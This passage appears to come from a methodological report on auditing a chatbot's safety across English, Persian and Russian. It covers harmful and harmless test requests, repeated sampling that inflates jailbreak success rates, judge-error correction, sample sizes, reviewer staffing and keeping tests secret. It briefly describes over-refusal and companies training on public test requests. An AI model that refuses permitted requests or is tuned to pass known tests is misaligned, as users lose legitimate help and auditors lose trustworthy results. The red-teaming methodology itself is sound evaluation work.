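The auditors start with 450 harmful scenarios in all three languages. To avoid favouring one language, native speakers write 150 scenarios in each, and other native speakers adapt them for the remaining two. For example, a fake text message from an Iranian bank becomes one from an American bank in English and one from a Russian or Kazakh bank in Russian.

Some harms are specific to one country, such as a fraud that depends on its rules for military service. Native speakers write another 100 scenarios per language to cover these harms, including Afghanistan as well as Iran, and Kazakhstan as well as Russia. These can reveal local weaknesses, but the auditors leave them out of comparisons between languages because nobody knows whether the Persian ones are as hard as the Russian ones.

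Each harmful request has a harmless counterpart on the same topic. For a request to write a fraudulent bank message, the counterpart could be a question about how to recognise one. The harmless requests reveal over-refusal. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of requests written in code, includes harmless requests for the same reason.

Each of the 550 scenarios has a harmful and a harmless request, and the writers produce a formal and an everyday version of both, for a total of 2,200 requests per language. Persian in Latin letters and Russian with altered spelling have their own smaller sets.

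Before any testing, someone who knows the company's usage policy confirms that helping with each harmful request would violate that policy. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, checked ten political requests from an earlier jailbreak study against OpenAI's policy. One was a clear violation, seven were borderline, and two were fine.

### Running the tests

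The auditors send every request to the model without its classifiers and then to the full product. In this invented example, they count the harmful requests that get harmful help:

| | English | Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful help from the model alone | 45 of 450 (10%) | 45 of 450 (10%) |
| Of these, cases that the classifiers stop | 36 | 18 |
| Harmful help from the full product | 9 of 450 (2%) | 27 of 450 (6%) |

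The model refuses equally well in both languages, so more refusal training in Persian would not address the cause of the gap. The company needs a better Persian classifier.

The auditors ask for five answers to each request, using the product's normal settings. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models 20 times each, with different amounts of randomness. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different verdicts across tries, such as a refusal on one and partial help on another. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the overall verdict 92.5% of the time.

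Larsen recommends collecting one answer per request when randomness is off, three when it is low, and more when it is high. Stability also varied by topic, with almost 90% of the copyright requests unstable but none of the 15 about self-harm. Many of the changes therefore came from requests where the line between acceptable and harmful is unclear.

Results can vary between runs even with randomness turned off. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, repeated runs with identical settings changed 1.0% to 4.3% of the verdicts. Most of the changes cancelled out, so the averages moved less than the individual results.

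The auditors also need to check the test itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts an earlier method with two useful controls. One is a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. The auditors would run the English requests twice and treat any difference as noise. The other is a positive control, a case with a known effect. The auditors could use a model with its refusals removed. If the Persian test failed to show that this model was unsafe, the test would be at fault.

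### Grading the answers

Collecting five answers to each of 2,200 requests in two configurations produces 22,000 answers per language, so a judge model has to grade most of them. Native speakers grade a sample of 1,000 per language. If two people independently grade each answer in the sample and spend three minutes on each, they need a combined 100 hours per language, plus time for a third person to settle disagreements.

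The annotators don't see the judge's verdict or know whether an answer came from the model alone or the full product. In the government institutes' first joint test, annotators could see the judge's verdict. They sort answers into harmful help, refusals, safe answers, and confused or irrelevant answers. The last group is separate so that failures caused by a model's poor Persian aren't counted as caution.

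Two Persian speakers may disagree about what is harmful, so auditors should publish the written instructions given to annotators and how often the annotators disagreed.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they measure the same thing and measure it accurately. Their paper covers comparisons between AI systems and between jailbreak methods, but both conditions apply equally to comparisons between languages.

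Rates often fail the first condition because testers allow different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one study that collected 392 answers per request for its own jailbreak method but only one per request for a rival method. For its own method, the study counted a success if the answer that looked most harmful was judged harmful. If a request has a 1% chance of getting harmful help on each try, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

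Simply repeating a request can look like a powerful jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B up to 50 times each with high randomness, and 83% succeeded at least once. An earlier study that took one answer per request reported 31% for the same requests and model. The studies used different judges, and some of the requests were not really harmful, but most of the increase probably came from the extra tries.

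An auditor could create a false gap between languages by repeating requests more often in one than in the other. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful help in 5% of its answers to every request, in both English and Persian. An auditor who sends each request once will find a failure rate of about 5%. One who sends each request five times, and counts it as a failure if any answer is harmful, will find about 23%. If the auditor retries only the Persian requests whose first answers were hard to understand, the retries alone will make Persian look less safe.

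For every language, the auditors should publish both the rate per answer, which is closer to the risk for an ordinary user, and the share of requests that succeed at least once in five tries, which is closer to what a persistent attacker can achieve.

They also have to decide which requests the 450 scenarios represent. AI 800-3, a publication from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes between a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions and its accuracy on the wider range of questions that the set represents. If the failure rate on these scenarios is 6%, the rate for Persian phishing requests in general is less certain, because another team would have written different scenarios.

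### How many requests the audit needs

Suppose the true failure rate is 5% in English and 10% in Persian. A small test could easily miss the difference. Auditors usually want an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the size they care about (80% power), and at most a 5% chance of reporting a gap when there is none. With independent requests, the number needed in each language is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

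Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and 0.84 from the 80% power. For 5% and 10%:

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 430

Smaller rates need much larger tests, even if one is still double the other:

| Failure rates to tell apart | Requests per language |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 5% and 10% | about 430 |
| 3% and 6% | about 750 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |

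The 450 scenarios are therefore enough to detect a doubling from 5% to 10%, but the auditors would need more harmless requests to detect a doubling of a false alarm rate from 3% to 6%.

Rewording a request adds less information than writing a new one, because a model that fails on one wording is likely to fail on the others. If the auditors wrote 86 scenarios in five wordings each, they would have 430 requests. With a correlation of 0.5 between wordings, those would give only as much information as about 143 independent requests. For the same reason, five answers to each of 450 requests give less information than one answer to each of 2,250 different requests. *A Calibrated Instrument* accounts for this by resampling whole questions, with all their wordings, when it estimates uncertainty.

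Matched scenarios reduce the number of tests needed, because auditors can compare the English and Persian results pair by pair. Suppose 3% of scenarios fail in both languages, 2% only in English and 7% only in Persian. The failure rates are again 5% and 10%, but about 280 pairs are enough. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing test results, can use simulation to estimate how many pairs are needed. Auditors could also use item response theory, as Zhang and colleagues did, to find matched requests that are unusually hard in one language.

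Auditors should set the largest acceptable gap between two languages before testing, then check whether the data rule out a larger one. The absence of a statistically significant gap is not evidence enough that a product is equally safe in both languages. If the failure rate is 5% in both, testing 430 independent requests in each will typically estimate the difference to within plus or minus 3 percentage points. With 100 requests in each, the margin is about 6 points, which is too wide to show that the product meets a 5-point limit.

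Very low limits on the failure rate need a different calculation. If a product fails on none of 300 severe requests, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a product with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time. To support a limit of 0.5%, auditors need about 600 requests with no failures. If a product fails on 4 of 1,000 requests, the observed rate is 0.4%, but the true rate could be about 0.9%.

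An audit with many comparisons will find some gaps by chance. If auditors compare languages separately for 12 kinds of harm at the 5% significance level, and the comparisons are independent, they have a 46% chance of at least one false finding even when no real gaps exist. *evalci* includes standard corrections for this. The auditors should also name their main comparisons before seeing any results, so that nobody can pick the most flattering or most alarming ones.

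### Correcting for the judge's errors

To correct the judge's failure rate, the auditors use the answers that people also graded. The correction needs the judge's sensitivity (1 minus its miss rate) and its specificity (1 minus its false alarm rate). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that dates from 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

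Suppose the judge labels 6% of the answers harmful in each case:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 4.5% |
| 0.70 | 0.98 | 5.9% |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 2.3% |

With a specificity of 0.98, the judge wrongly flags about 2% of harmless answers, or about a third of the 6%. Lowering sensitivity by 20 points raises the corrected rate by 1.4 points, while lowering specificity by only 2 points cuts that rate in half. When failures are rare, almost all answers are safe, so even a small error rate on safe answers has a large effect.

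This affects which answers people should grade. Suppose the judge grades 1,000 independent answers and people grade another 400 to measure its errors. If half of the 400 are harmful, Lee, Zeng and colleagues' uncertainty formula puts the true rate in the first row between about 1% and 7%. If only 50 are harmful, the range narrows slightly, to between 2% and 7%. Both ranges are much wider than a figure like "4.5%" suggests.

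The auditors have to measure the judge's errors separately in each language. Suppose the first row of the table describes English. In Persian, the judge labels 5% of answers harmful, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.99. The correct Persian rate is 6.8%, higher than the English 4.5%. But if the auditors save money by using the English error rates for Persian, they get 3.4% and conclude that Persian is safer.

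*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this kind of reversal when comparing two models on biology questions. For one judge, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's, where 1 is a perfect judge and 0 is guessing. Correcting both models' scores with one set of error rates made the more accurate model look worse. The paper didn't compare languages, but the government institutes' results give little reason to expect a judge to make the same errors in Persian as in English.

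Equal overall accuracy doesn't make a judge's results comparable either. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured failure rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of errors on the two systems.

For a fairly safe product, the hardest part will be finding enough harmful answers to measure the judge's sensitivity. At a failure rate of 5%, a random sample of 1,000 answers contains only about 50 harmful ones. The auditors can add answers from a weaker model, but those may be easier for the judge to detect. If the judge's score is close to 0 in Persian, no formula can correct the result, and people will have to grade the answers.

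### Auditing the reviewers

A product can do well in these tests even if nobody at the company could read a Persian account that its classifiers flagged. The auditors should examine the staff as well:

| What to measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Native reviewers in each language | Staff and agency records, plus a short reading test with slang and dialect |
| Hours covered | Shift records for several months, including nights, weekends and Nowruz, the Persian new year |
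| Response times | Time from flag to decision for every urgent case, including the slowest |
| Quality of decisions | Seeded cases with known answers |

The number of reviewers alone can overstate how well a language is covered. Two reviewers who each work 40 hours cover at most 80 of the 168 hours in a week, and fewer if their shifts overlap. A reviewer listed as a Persian speaker may also spend most of the week on English cases.

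Seeded cases are test accounts that the auditors create with the company's permission. Some imitate an influence operation or a fraud. Others are harmless but look suspicious, such as one that poses as an Iranian user quoting a protest slogan that sounds like a death threat when translated literally. Only a few senior employees should know about the accounts, because reviewers who expect a test will work more carefully.

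Suppose the company promises to decide 95% of urgent cases within 24 hours. If the auditors place 60 seeded cases at random times and reviewers decide all of them in time, that supports the promise fairly strongly. Twenty cases would be weaker evidence, because a team that met the deadline only 90% of the time would have a 12% chance of deciding all 20 in time. The auditors should also count the cases that never reached a reviewer, because the classifiers failed on those, not the staff.

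### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act's rules for reporting moderator numbers could serve as a model for publishing some of this information. Article 42, in the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires very large platforms and search engines to report these numbers at least every six months. The numbers include staff who handle users' notices and complaints.

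The companies also have to describe the training and support that moderators receive, according to DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023). These duties apply to a chatbot company only if its product counts as a very large platform or search engine.

The duty covers only official EU languages, so it leaves out Russian and Persian. A moderator in Riga who reads both Latvian and Russian could appear only in the Latvian figure. Haj Taleb calls this a blind spot in *Making the Digital Service Act Work in Arabic* and proposes an amendment, citing Arabic as the clearest case of an excluded language that many people in the EU use. The argument applies just as well to Russian in Latvia and Estonia.

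The reports have still been useful for comparing languages. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* combined the published counts for six companies with estimates of how much content each language had. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had far fewer moderators per unit of content than English, ranging from 55% of the English level on YouTube to 7.5% on Twitter/X. Including Arabic suggests that at least one company reported more than the law required, so companies could also report counts for Russian and Persian.

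An AI company that adopted the same format would need to add response times and the results of seeded cases.

### Who could carry out the audit

Government institutes are best placed to run the complete technical test. Several have already jointly tested models and agents in Persian. Signal and Syntax's *NIST expands CAISI agreements for pre-deployment frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that CAISI, a testing centre within NIST, can examine models before release and send the developers feedback. Institutes can also handle weapons-related requests that would be unsafe for a university to store. But an institute may keep its results private, and its government may have a stake in what counts as Russian or Iranian propaganda.

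Universities have native speakers and can publish what they find. With an ordinary account, researchers there can test the finished product but can't switch off its classifiers or inspect staff records. Their harmful test requests also look like real misuse, so the company might ban them before they finish. They would need written permission to test, and ideally access to the model without its safeguards.

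Outside auditors could soon have better access than either. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire them by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The pledge adds a hiring deadline to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September, but sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

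The auditors' assignment doesn't appear to cover languages. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says the auditor assesses whether a company's controls on its most advanced models are working. Mascellino lists the risks as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. That summary doesn't mention languages, and neither do the December commitments described in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

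An auditor could reasonably argue that a control against biological weapons isn't working if it fails in Persian. But a company could hire an auditor to test only in English and still keep its pledge. Mascellino's list doesn't include fraud and influence operations, which matter more in everyday Russian and Persian use.

The companies have promised to adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. If those standards named the languages to test, the auditors would have a definite requirement to check. Each company's board committee, which is supposed to receive the auditors' reports, could also ask for results by language. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, so outsiders will have little reason to trust a favourable result unless the auditor publishes its methods and error rates.

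It may be best to divide the work. A university could write the Russian and Persian requests and recruit the annotators, while an outside auditor runs the requests on the company's systems and examines staff records. A government institute could handle the most dangerous requests.

### Keeping the test secret and the annotators safe

A company can train on test requests once it has seen them, which is already a concern with the public requests in MultiJail. Auditors can check for this by publishing some requests and keeping similar ones secret. If the chatbot fails on 2% of the public requests and 8% of the secret ones, it was probably trained on the public ones.

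The test requests are hard to keep secret because the company's servers receive every one. Auditors can require the company not to keep the requests or train on them, but they will have trouble verifying that it complied. They can also replace some of the requests each year and keep the rest so that results are comparable across years. For tests of the full product, ordinary accounts are better than accounts the company knows belong to auditors, since it could apply stricter settings to auditors.

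NIST is building a service that solves part of this problem. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a voluntary programme, launched in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers can't see. Researchers can contribute their own datasets, and NIST will run leading models on them. The first tasks involve quantum science, genomics and public safety videos. NIST plans to add language tasks later, and a university could then submit a secret Persian test.

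If the auditors keep every request secret, outsiders can't check whether the requests are any good. The auditors could publish the instructions for writing them, a sample from each category, and the full set once they stop using it. Independent native speakers could examine the unpublished requests under a confidentiality agreement.

Annotators may take personal risks that don't arise in English. Someone in Iran or Russia who grades answers about protests or the war in Ukraine could get into trouble with the authorities, and annotators abroad may have relatives there. Auditors should keep annotators' names out of published reports, store identities separately from the grades, and let annotators decline topics. They should also limit the hours annotators spend on violent or sexual material and pay for psychological support.

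Recruiting only people who live abroad would reduce the danger but could distort the results. Someone who left Tehran 20 years ago may not know the slang that teenagers there use now, and may have different political views from people who stayed. As a compromise, people inside the country could write and grade requests about ordinary fraud, while people abroad handle the political ones. The auditors would need to state where each group of annotators lives, without giving enough detail to identify anyone.
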